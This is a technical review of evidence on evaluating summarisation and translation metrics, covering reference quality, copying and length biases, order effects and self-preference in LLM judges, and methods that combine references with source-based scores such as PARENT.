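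The check on quality has the same weakness. Deutsch and colleagues used ROUGE and similar metrics instead of human ratings, which they say would have been too expensive to collect. A low ROUGE-2 score against poor references is weak evidence that a summary is bad, although a summary whose sentences were chosen separately may well read badly.

Source-based metrics penalise text that is better than their own best output, but scraped references also penalise summaries that improve on them. The choice therefore depends on which standard is better. On XSum, raters found GPT-3's summaries far more faithful than the references, so a machine-written standard could be better there.

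The bias against human writing also seems to depend on how a metric was trained. It was weaker for COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings of translations, including some written by people. By contrast, QuestEval weights its questions using a model trained to predict which ones the CNN/DailyMail references answer. QuestEval needs no reference when it scores a summary, but it still depends on those references, which are the highlights that many summarisation systems learned from.

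A metric that favours systems whose output resembles its own doesn't necessarily distort the ranking, since two good translations of a sentence will resemble each other. Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found no sign that the metric Prism-src ranked systems too high because of this resemblance. Deutsch and colleagues accept that the study found no harm to the rankings, but reply that their own correlations show that the bias exists.

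Any metric is sometimes wrong, and a system optimised for high scores will exploit some of those errors, whatever the quality of human references. In the mFACE experiments, for example, filtering the training data with an entailment model improved the system's scores from that model far more than its human ratings.

Researchers can reduce this problem by grading the system with a metric that was not used to build it, as PrefixNLI does. This is only partly effective if the metric makes the same mistakes as the model used to build the system, so some human ratings are still necessary.

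Deutsch and colleagues accept that a reference has no obvious benefit for judging whether a summary is faithful to its article. They recommend using source-based metrics to describe how a system behaves, but not as a target to maximise. Even this limited use requires a metric that measures what its name suggests, and several seem to measure something simpler.

### Scores that reward copying

An article supports nearly any sentence copied from it, so a metric that measures only support should give copied text a high score. But if a metric relies on copying as a sign of support, it will inaccurately score summaries that use new words.

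*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tests this with two entailment metrics. FactCC scores the summary as a whole, and DAE scores the grammatical links between its words. The paper compares both with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Density doesn't measure meaning, so a true summary and a false one with the same amount of copying get the same score.

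Across summaries by 16 SummEval systems, FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness but 0.59 with density. The figures for DAE were 0.38 and 0.76. The team then measured how often each metric put two systems in the same order as the human raters. The last column covers only systems that copied relatively little and had a human rating above 4.5 out of 5:

| Metric | Correct order, all pairs of systems | Correct order, faithful systems that copy little |
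|---|---|---|
| Share of the summary's words in the article | 57% | 27% |
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Density, a measure of copying, did as well as the trained metrics in both columns. Across all the systems, those that copied long passages also tended to be more faithful, so density was enough to rank them. It stopped working for systems that all copied little. Random guessing would order half the pairs correctly, so the existing metrics did worse than guessing on the systems that researchers most wanted to compare. The exact percentages in the last column are uncertain because a subset of 16 systems gives few independent comparisons and their human ratings were close together.

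The bottom row shows that the fault can be reduced. Durmus and colleagues trained a language model to classify summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and trained a second component to predict density from the same internal representation. They adjusted the representation so that the second component failed, which forced the classifier to rely on other evidence. The result for systems that copy little was 59%, much better than before but still not good.

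FactCC and DAE are old, and newer metrics can do more than detect copying, as the LLM judges did on XSum in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. But heavy paraphrase still causes errors in 2026, as it did for GauntletScore on XSum.

### Ratings that reward length

Summary length limits ROUGE scores against the article, and it also affects metrics that use a language model's probabilities. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) found that most versions of two such metrics, BARTScore and GPTScore, gave higher scores to longer summaries when they used the article as the standard. Versions trained on XSum's one-sentence references favoured shorter summaries.

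Human raters may have the same tendency. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues collected four kinds of human judgement on summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles by 12 systems. In the first three, raters gave a score from 1 to 5:

- how much they liked the summary, without seeing the article
- how well the summary covered the article's important information
- how similar the summary's content was to the reference.

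For the fourth, the researchers split each reference into single facts, and raters marked which facts the summary contained. The researchers then lowered the scores of summaries longer than the reference.

These are the correlations between the systems' average scores:

| | Rating against the article | Rating against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, without the article | 0.93 | −0.06 |
| Length of the summary | 0.88 | −0.55 |
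| Facts shared with the reference | −0.09 | 0.76 |
| Rating against the reference | −0.25 | – |

Ratings against the article and against the reference were meant to measure the same quality, but they had a slightly negative correlation. Ratings against the article were almost the same as ratings by people who hadn't read it. In a smaller check, four raters scored summaries with and without the article. A rater's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores without it, but only at 0.19 with other raters' scores with the article. Personal taste apparently influenced the ratings more than any shared view of what was important.

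This is good evidence that a general question about coverage produces unreliable ratings, but weaker evidence that the reference gives the right answer. Average summary length ranged from 56 to 78 words across the systems, and a longer summary has room for more of the article's important content, so some of the correlation with length may be justified. The references averaged 55 words, and when they are the standard, anything a longer summary adds counts against it, whether or not it is useful.

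Raters agreed far more on which facts a summary shared with the reference (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on how well it covered the article (0.22). But comparing a summary with the reference was an easier task, because someone else had already decided which facts mattered. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that importance is subjective and that a reference may not be a true gold standard.

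The choice of human ratings also affects which metrics look good. For the same summaries, ROUGE-1 had a system-level correlation of 0.84 with ratings made against the reference and −0.21 with ratings made against the article. It helps to ask raters narrower questions, such as whether the article supports a particular claim. It also helps to report length as a separate property, as Liu, Fabbri and colleagues recommend.

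### Do language models favour their own writing?

BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore are the clearest cases of a metric that is also a generator. Each uses a language model to calculate how probable the summary is, given the article or the reference. A model generates text by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so it would probably give its own summaries high scores.

Liu, Moosavi and Lin tested 20 metrics of this type on summaries of 500 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The metrics tended to give their highest scores to summaries by the model they were built on, especially when the metric and the summariser used versions of that model with the same size and training. The effect was stronger when the metric compared the summary with the article rather than the reference. Metrics also gave higher scores to systems trained on the same dataset as the metric.

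A model may score its own work highly because the work is better, or because it misjudges hard cases regardless of who wrote the text. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations from bias in LLM judges. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge would still choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured the probability again. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference.

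On a set of general instructions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B had a 39% probability of choosing its own answer when it was worse and a 32% probability of choosing another model's worse answer, which leaves only seven percentage points of self-preference. For Gemma 2 9B, 23 of the original 44 points remained. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with 16 models. On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The tests covered mathematics, code and translation as well as news summaries, so the average isn't an estimate for summaries alone.

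Self-preference is therefore real in some models but smaller than early studies suggested. It is easy to avoid, at least partly, by choosing a judge unrelated to the systems being compared. A general preference for machine writing, which Fang and colleagues suspected in small LLM judges, would be harder to avoid. Length can't explain their result, because both summaries in each pair were about 100 words long.

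### Verdicts that depend on order and layout

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how consistent LLM judges are. The study used 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. Four open-weight models summarised each article, and four judges compared every pair of summaries twice, once in each order, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge.

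At first, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons. The team then limited every summary to about 10% of the article's length, using a program that counted the words in each draft and sent it back for rewriting until it was close to the target. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although winners were now only about one word longer than losers on average. Some of the original advantage may have been fair, because the extra words could have added useful content, but controlling length makes it much easier to tell what a judge is responding to.

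The order of the summaries had a large effect even after length control. When the two summaries were swapped, judges changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, so one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong. These reversals also depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

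In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. This may not hold generally, because Fang and colleagues also put the article first, and their larger judges favoured the last summary. They found that order had more effect when the two summaries had similar wording. In the *Guardian* study, reversed pairs were hardly more alike than the others, but nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, so such a pattern would have been hard to detect.

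Zarei and colleagues tried two remedies together. The judge first wrote an assessment of each summary on four qualities, then compared the summaries on each quality with the option of calling them equal. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order, including changes between a preference and "equal":

| Judge | Simple choice, article first | Simple choice, article last | Both remedies, article first | Both remedies, article last |
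|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27 | 49 | 18 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25 | 24 | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53 | 33 | 18 | 13 |

The verdicts became more stable in seven of the eight settings. The paper reports that instability fell by 44% to 65% in all eight, but its baseline is a judge that compares the four qualities separately without either remedy, which was usually less stable than a simple choice. Much of the improvement comes from judges calling the summaries equal. With both remedies, they did so in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in only 9% to 29%. "Equal" may be the right answer for summaries of similar quality, but the study has no human ratings to confirm it. Offering "equal" on its own made a simple choice less stable in six of the eight settings.

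Judges had the most trouble with informativeness, the quality closest to coverage. With both remedies, the median rate of changed verdicts was 43% for informativeness, 15% for consistency with the article, 10% for coherence and 4% for fluency. This fits the evidence that human raters disagreed about which content was important.

Unstable verdicts do less harm to a ranking of systems than to a choice between two summaries. If a judge sees each pair in both orders and a reversed verdict counts as a tie, neither system gains from its position. In the *Guardian* study, agreement between pairs of judges on individual comparisons was only 0.29 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the four judges ranked the summarisers in broadly similar orders. Averaging doesn't remove biases that the judges share, such as a preference for longer summaries, or the tastes of individual judges. GPT-4o-mini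 gave one summariser a win rate about 14 points above the other judges' average, while GPT-OSS-120b gave it one 10 to 15 points below. GPT-OSS-120b rated its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' average, so in this case the choice of judge mattered far more than self-preference.

These judges are all older or smaller than the current frontier models, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so the percentages may be too high for today's best judges. Swapping the order is still a useful way to test them because it reveals errors without human labels.

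### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence comes from English, so we can conclude little from it about many of the languages in XL-Sum. *Beyond N-Grams* reports that a 2024 study of summarisation metrics by Forde and colleagues covered only three languages, and that other multilingual tests left out languages whose words change form a great deal or omitted metrics based on language models. *Beyond N-Grams* covers eight languages from four structural families.

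A source-based metric can fail in a language that its model handles badly, even if it works well in English, as the mFACE entailment model's scores for Japanese showed. Training on human ratings seems to help, even in languages that the ratings don't cover, as the SEAHORSE metric's results on XL-Sum showed. Using references doesn't remove the problem, because BERTScore, a reference-based metric, also depends on a multilingual model.

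### Questions that the article can't settle

What a summary should include depends on the reader, so even a perfectly accurate and consistent judge couldn't work it out from the article alone. A reference supplies one writer's choice, which makes scoring more consistent but doesn't make that choice right for every reader. Researchers can instead give the judge a standard by telling both the judge and the system who the summary is for and how long it should be, though someone still has to choose the audience and length.

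The article may also be wrong. Suppose it says that a bridge will close for eight weeks, but the council's official notice says ten. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, and correcting the figure would make it true but unsupported by the article. A reference seldom helps, because its writer usually relied on the same article. It is therefore better to assess faithfulness and truth separately. A faithfulness score shows whether the summariser introduced an error, and a check against other sources can find errors in the article. In news or medicine, where readers may act on a summary, the second check matters as much as the first.

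Long documents cause a more practical problem, because a claim is unsupported only if nothing in the whole document supports it. Suppose a checker compares a false claim with $k$ passages and has a probability $\varepsilon$ of wrongly accepting each one as support. If the errors are independent, the probability of accepting the claim is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If a model checks an unsupported claim against each source passage and wrongly finds support 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for ten passages and 63% for a hundred. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, but the same effect appeared in the SAUCE experiments when an entailment model searched whole phone conversations. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but also rejects more supported claims.

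Comparing a summary with a short reference is much easier than comparing it with a long source document, for both people and software. But the reference leaves out most of the document, so a claim missing from the reference may still be true to the source. Checking whether the claim is supported requires going back to the document.

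## Do better references, or references combined with the source, solve the problem?

Better references can make reference-based metrics agree much more closely with human ratings. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues replaced XSum's references with freelancers' summaries, for example, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness went from negative to positive. Commissioning summaries is slow, so researchers have also asked language models to rewrite or replace references. Others have kept the existing references and also compared summaries with the source.

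### New translations and new wording

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tested new references for machine translation in detail, using 1,997 English sentences from the 2019 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The sentences already had an official German translation, and professional linguists produced a new one. Other linguists then paraphrased both translations, changing the wording as much as they could while keeping the meaning.

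The paraphrases were meant to remove *translationese*, the traces of the original language that human translators leave in word order and phrasing. A metric that counts shared words rewards systems that leave the same traces. The team compared the references by how well BLEU then ranked 22 systems:

| Reference | Accuracy according to raters (0–100) | BLEU's Kendall correlation with the human ranking |
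|---|---|---|
| Official translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| New translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Official translation, paraphrased | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| New translation, paraphrased | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| All four at once | – | 0.75 |

The paraphrases had the lowest accuracy ratings but were more useful as references than the texts they came from. The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU ranked about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems correctly. Using all four references at once hardly helped, because the paraphrases added few matches beyond those from the ordinary translations.

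The matching phrases suggest why paraphrasing worked. With ordinary references, the winning system's most frequent four-token match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, fewer words matched, but the matches were more informative about the content. The most frequent included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and a phrase about a magnitude 7.5 earthquake.

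In another test, raters preferred two systems designed to write natural German to a plainer one. BLEU ranked the plainer system first with the official reference and last with the paraphrased one. The scores with the paraphrased reference were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, so the correct order depended on very small differences.

These references already had roughly the right content. Paraphrasing helps less with a scraped summary, because if the reference includes a £13m price that isn't in the article, a careful paraphrase will include it too.

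### Paraphrases by a language model

*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* tests a cheaper version of the same idea. It uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, for example with synonyms or a different sentence structure. Each candidate then gets its highest score against the original reference or any of the rewrites.

The extra references raised the share of system pairs that BLEU ordered correctly from 71.5% to 77.7% on translations from 2022. BERTScore improved from 77.4% to 82.1%, while BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, stayed at 84.7%. On SummEval, the extra references raised correlations with human ratings for almost every combination of metric and rated quality. They also helped an LLM judge that compared summaries with references.

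It matters that the highest score is used rather than the average. When the researchers averaged the scores over the versions, correlations for individual translations fell below those with a single reference for two of the three language pairs. A good translation may match one version closely and the others poorly, in which case averaging lowers its score.

Another GPT-3.5 model classified 94.6% of the rewritten sentences as keeping the original meaning. But one of the ten instructions was to change the tense, which could turn "the centre will open" into "the centre opened". The highest-score rule would then give a high score to a summary with the same error. Removing the versions that failed the meaning check made almost no difference in these tests, so the problem was apparently rare or had little effect on the correlations.

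*References Matter* found that adding human references, which differ in content as well as wording, improved summary-level correlations on SummEval, where the systems predate modern language models. On GUMSum, where all four systems were language models, the additional references had no effect or made the correlations slightly worse. A shortage of references therefore doesn't explain why these metrics do poorly on newer models' summaries.

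### References written by a language model

A language model can also write a new reference directly from the article, which removes whatever the scraped reference had added. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* to compare 19 small models on 2,000 articles. They cite an estimate that a freelance writer needs about 15 minutes per summary. At that rate, freelancers would need nearly 1,600 hours to write new references for the 6,370 XL-Sum articles that Gilhuly and Shahzad used.

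Before ranking the small models, the team checked the new references on three sets of summaries that people had already rated. Each cell gives the system-level Kendall correlation with the original references and then with two-sentence references by Qwen1.5-72B:

| Metric and quality | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, relevance | 0.67 → 0.78 | 0.26 → 0.71 | 0.37 → 0.45 |
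| BERTScore, relevance | 0.62 → 0.75 | 0.22 → 0.63 | 0.45 → 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L, coherence | 0.42 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.24 |
| BERTScore, coherence | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.43 → 0.60 |

Relevance improved in every case, and ROUGE-L improved most on XSum, which has the noisiest references. Coherence got worse on XSum, perhaps because its original references are well-written single sentences. Xu and colleagues used a source-based detector to measure faithfulness and didn't test whether the new references helped to measure it.

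As with source-based metrics, a machine-written reference may favour models that write like the one that generated it. Xu and colleagues tried to limit this bias by scoring every model against references from both Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B and averaging the results.

Their published scores allow a rough check for favouritism towards models from the reference writer's own family. Llama 3.2 3B led Phi-3 Mini by an average of less than 0.1 BERTScore points with Qwen's references and 0.7 points with Llama 2's. But Gemma 1.1 and Phi-2, which aren't Llama models, gained even more from the switch to Llama 2's references. The choice of writer clearly affects close comparisons, but it doesn't consistently favour models from the same family.

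Averaging over references from two writers can't remove habits that most language models share. *References Matter* warns that the models' outputs vary less than human writing and that using them as references could introduce biases. A machine-written reference also has the same fault as a poor human one once the candidate summaries surpass it.

### Averaging a reference score with a source score

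When researchers don't know how good the references are, they can hedge by also using the source. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) averaged ROUGE-1 with a new metric that measures how many of the source's most distinctive phrases appear in the summary. The new metric needs no reference and very little compute.

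It starts from *tf-idf*, which is high for a phrase that occurs often in one document but rarely in the rest of a collection. The n-grams of the document are ranked by this value. An n-gram $t$ with tf-idf $w_t$ and rank $r_t$ gets the weight

$$W_t = \tanh\left(\frac{w_t}{r_t}\right)$$

Dividing by the rank concentrates the weight on the top few n-grams, and the tanh function keeps every weight below 1. The score of a summary $s$ of a document $d$ is the share of the total weight that the summary covers, multiplied by a length penalty $\alpha$:

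$$m(s,d) = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{t\in s} W_t}{\sum_{t\in d} W_t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(20\,\frac{|s|}{|d|}-10\right)}$$

Suppose a document has four n-grams, with tf-idf values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.66, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.05, which add up to 1.17. A summary with the first and third n-grams scores 0.83/1.17, or 0.71, before the penalty.

The penalty reduces the score of a copy of the whole document from perfect to almost 0, because $\alpha$ falls to 0.5 at half the document's length and to 0.00005 at full length. But $\alpha$ is still 0.9997 for a summary a tenth as long as the document, so ordinary summaries can gain by being longer. On SummEval, the scores of individual summaries correlated at 0.32 with length and only 0.24 with human ratings of relevance. They correlated at 0.03 with ratings of consistency, so the metric is useless for detecting unsupported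 content.

To test the combination, Gigant and colleagues replaced a growing share of the references with three random sentences from the source, repeating the random draw 20 times. ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings of relevance fell as they replaced more references. The new metric's correlation stayed the same because the metric doesn't use references. The average of the two metrics was less affected than ROUGE-1 alone.

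This is good evidence about references that miss the main point, but it provides little evidence about references that add details not in the source, the more common fault in XSum and XL-Sum, because sentences copied from the source are entirely faithful to it.

The team also compared metrics using the undamaged references. The LLM judge here is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which rated relevance from the source. The figures are system-level correlations with human ratings of relevance:

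| Metric | SummEval | Scientific papers | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| chrF (counts shared runs of characters) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Tf-idf metric | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| LLM judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1 + chrF | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-1 + tf-idf metric | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE-1 + LLM judge | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
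| BERTScore + LLM judge | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

On SummEval, the judge was far better than ROUGE-1, and adding ROUGE-1 raised the judge's correlation only from 0.88 to 0.91. On GovReport, a set of long government reports, ROUGE-1 alone reached 0.92 and the judge only 0.63. This is evidence against the claim that source-based scoring is generally better for relevance. The test was small, with 12 systems and 18 documents, and the judge is an old model that may have scored summaries poorly because the reports were long. But three newer judges also did poorly on coverage of government reports in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

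The argument for combining references with the source is that it avoids the worst results. ROUGE-1 and the judge each fell to about 0.6 on one dataset, while their average never fell below 0.85. Some of this benefit may come from averaging two metrics, whether or not one uses the source. ROUGE-1 combined with chrF, which also needs references, averaged 0.85 over the three datasets, the same as ROUGE-1 combined with the tf-idf metric.

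A standard formula shows when an average beats its parts. Suppose two metrics have the same spread, correlate with human ratings at $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and correlate with each other at $r$. Their average then correlates with human ratings at

$$\rho_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\rho_1+\rho_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

On both SummEval and GovReport, the average of ROUGE-1 and the judge beats the better of the two only if $r$ is below about 0.4. The formula is only approximate here because the published figures are rank correlations, but it explains why combining metrics can help on one dataset and hurt on another. It also shows why two metrics with the same bias combine poorly. If both give long summaries higher scores, $r$ will be high for a reason unrelated to quality.

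In the blog post *On navigating with a faulty compass*, Gigant recommends combining references with the source for web-scraped datasets, and suggests that future work could estimate the quality of each reference and give weak ones less weight.

### PARENT, which checks the reference against the source

A metric from 2019 already did something similar for text generated from tables. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) studied systems that turn the fact box of a Wikipedia biography into a sentence. The reference is the article's opening sentence, and 62% of the references they checked mentioned something that wasn't in the table.

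Their metric, PARENT, gives each n-gram $g$ a weight $w(g)$ between 0 and 1 for how well the table supports it. In the simplest version, this is the share of its words that appear in the table. With $m(g)$ for the number of times that $g$ matches between the candidate and the reference, precision is

$$P = \frac{\sum_g \big[m(g) + \big(c_{\text{cand}}(g)-m(g)\big)\,w(g)\big]}{\sum_g c_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

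A candidate's word therefore counts as correct if it is in the reference or the table. Recall has two parts:

$$R_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum_g m(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_g c_{\text{ref}}(g)\,w(g)}, \qquad R_{\text{table}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{LCS}(r_k,\text{candidate})}{|r_k|}$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't count reference words that the table doesn't support, so a candidate isn't penalized for omitting them. $R_{\text{table}}$ measures how much of each table entry the candidate includes, using the longest common subsequence, and averages this over the table's $K$ entries. PARENT combines the two as $R_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}R_{\text{table}}^{\lambda}$ and then combines the result with precision in an F1 score. By default, $1-\lambda$ is the share of the table that the reference covers, so a reference that leaves out more of the table gets less weight.

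Take an invented table with three entries: name, Ada Holt; birthplace, Leeds; job, painter. The reference is "Ada Holt is a painter in York", which adds York and omits Leeds. It covers two of the three entries, so $\lambda$ is 1/3. Counting single words only (the real metric uses n-grams of up to four words), the scores are:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | $P$ | $R_{\text{ref}}$ | $R_{\text{table}}$ | PARENT |
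|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Ada Holt is a painter from Leeds" | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| B: "Ada Holt is a painter in Paris" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| C: "Ada Holt is a painter in York" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

ROUGE-1 scores B, which contains an invented "Paris", above A, which is correct. PARENT ranks A above B but still puts C first, because it gives full credit for matching the reference's unsupported "York". Dhingra and colleagues accept this because they consider a system unlikely to produce the same extra detail as the reference on its own. That assumption was reasonable for small models in 2019, but it is much less safe for a language model that has probably read the Wikipedia article.

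PARENT did well in its main test, which used 8,800 human comparisons of texts about 1,100 people. Across four kinds of system, it had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings, compared with 0.52 for ROUGE. Across 13 settings of a single model, the figures were 0.76 and −0.59, so a developer who used ROUGE to choose the settings would have tended to choose worse ones. Giving BLEU the table as an extra reference produced lower correlations than PARENT, 0.69 across systems and 0.59 across settings.

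PARENT needed both uses of the table. Its average correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.17 without the support weights and to 0.33 without recall against the table. The test suited the metric, because raters had to count any information that was not in the table as a fault, even if it was true. PARENT was also much weaker on individual texts, where it agreed with the raters' choice between two candidates 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU.

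PARENT's advantage over BLEU shrank when the references were good. On a dataset whose references people had written for the purpose, the better version of PARENT averaged 0.85 and BLEU averaged 0.82. A later variant of PARENT, in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020), drops the reference and scores the text against the table alone.

PARENT's rules don't transfer directly to news. A summary can't cover most of an article the way a good description may cover most of a short table. A word's presence in the source is also much weaker evidence of support when the source is an article. A version of PARENT for summaries would need to check whole claims with an entailment model or an LLM judge.

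### What translation contests found

Every year, WMT collects new human ratings and uses them to test metrics that score with and without references. Its raters also score the human references as if they were another system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the reference came first in five of the six language pairs with usable data in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Its worst result was in Chinese to English in 2023, where it ranked 12th of 16 and raters found errors in 87% of its segments.

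The organisers responded to the 2023 problem by fixing the references. Freitag (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, describes a way to build synthetic references from the competing systems' outputs and their human ratings. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics* (2024) reports that high-quality synthetic references could produce stronger correlations with human judgement. This approach can improve a benchmark, but it saves little labour on a new one because it needs human ratings first.

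Some metrics also learn to tolerate poor references. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues, 2023) compared the Prism metric with a version trained on human ratings. The version trained on ratings was more robust when the reference was a machine translation.

References were still useful in 2024, even though some systems now outranked them. *TASER* (2025) lists the accuracy of that year's metrics at ordering pairs of systems, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty:

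| Metric | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 0.856 | 0.848 |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.852 | 0.802 |

All three did better with a reference. A reference can evidently help even if it isn't the best translation available, as long as the metric doesn't treat every difference from it as an error. XCOMET, for example, also uses the source and has learned from human ratings how much each kind of difference matters.

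The 2025 results were mixed. Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reports that large language models did well at ranking translation systems, but older reference-based metrics beat them at scoring individual segments. The contest's organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic rankings might favour systems that use metrics, including reference-free ones, to choose among several drafts. They said human evaluation would replace these rankings.

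Kim and colleagues corrupted good references in seven ways and counted how often a translation scored higher with the corrupted reference than with the clean one. Adding an unsupported sentence raised the score in at most 3% of cases for any metric. Replacing names with other names raised it in 98% of cases for chrF, 95% for BERTScore, 27% for XCOMET and 23% for MetricX.

The result for names is hard to accept as it stands. Changing a name in the reference should lower its overlap with a correct translation, yet chrF rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, and it rose less when more names changed. GPT-5.5 produced the corrupted references, which were probably closer to the translations in some other way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about names, although a metric could well miss a single wrong name in a long sentence.

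The same study explains a limit of averaging that holds whatever caused the result for names. Let $M$ be a metric's score with the clean reference, $\tilde M$ its score with the corrupted one, and $Q$ the score from the source alone. Then

$$\frac{M+Q}{2}-\frac{\tilde M+Q}{2} = \frac{M-\tilde M}{2}$$

Averaging the reference-based and source-based scores halves the effect of a bad reference, but the reference still shifts the result in the same direction. Halving the effect may be enough to correct a ranking when the source-based score clearly separates the systems, but averaging can't identify which references are bad.

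Kim and colleagues also tried using a large gap between the two scores to flag faulty references. This worked for obvious faults, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 for references that contained untranslated text or belonged to a neighbouring sentence. With XCOMET, it was no better than chance at detecting swapped names (0.52). An equivalent check for summaries might catch a stray "Read these too:" but miss an unsupported first name.

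### Should an LLM judge see a reference?

An LLM judge can read the source and the reference together, so there is no need to choose a formula for combining scores. The direct evidence from translation suggests that adding the reference makes little difference for a strong model. *TASER* used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, to assess translations step by step. At low reasoning effort, its accuracy was 0.872 without a reference and 0.864 with one. At high effort, the figures were 0.867 and 0.868. All four results were higher than those of the other 2024 metrics in the comparison.

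A reference could also make a judge rely less on the source. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that LLM judges of translation rely too much on the reference and make limited use of the source. If a summarisation judge did the same with an XSum reference, it might accept an unsupported date because the reference includes it, or mark down a summary for omitting that date.

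Better references seem to help judges that depend on them. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, a ChatGPT-based judge that compared each summary with a reference agreed more closely with people on all four SummEval qualities when it had ten extra versions of the reference. That judge was much weaker than current models, and the experiment didn't test whether having a reference is better than having none.

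Results from translation may also understate how much a reference can help a judge evaluate a summary. The source determines nearly everything a translation should say but not what a summary should include, and the judges that Zarei and colleagues tested were least stable when assessing what to include. A good reference could help with that, but one that leaves out the source's main points would mislead the judge.
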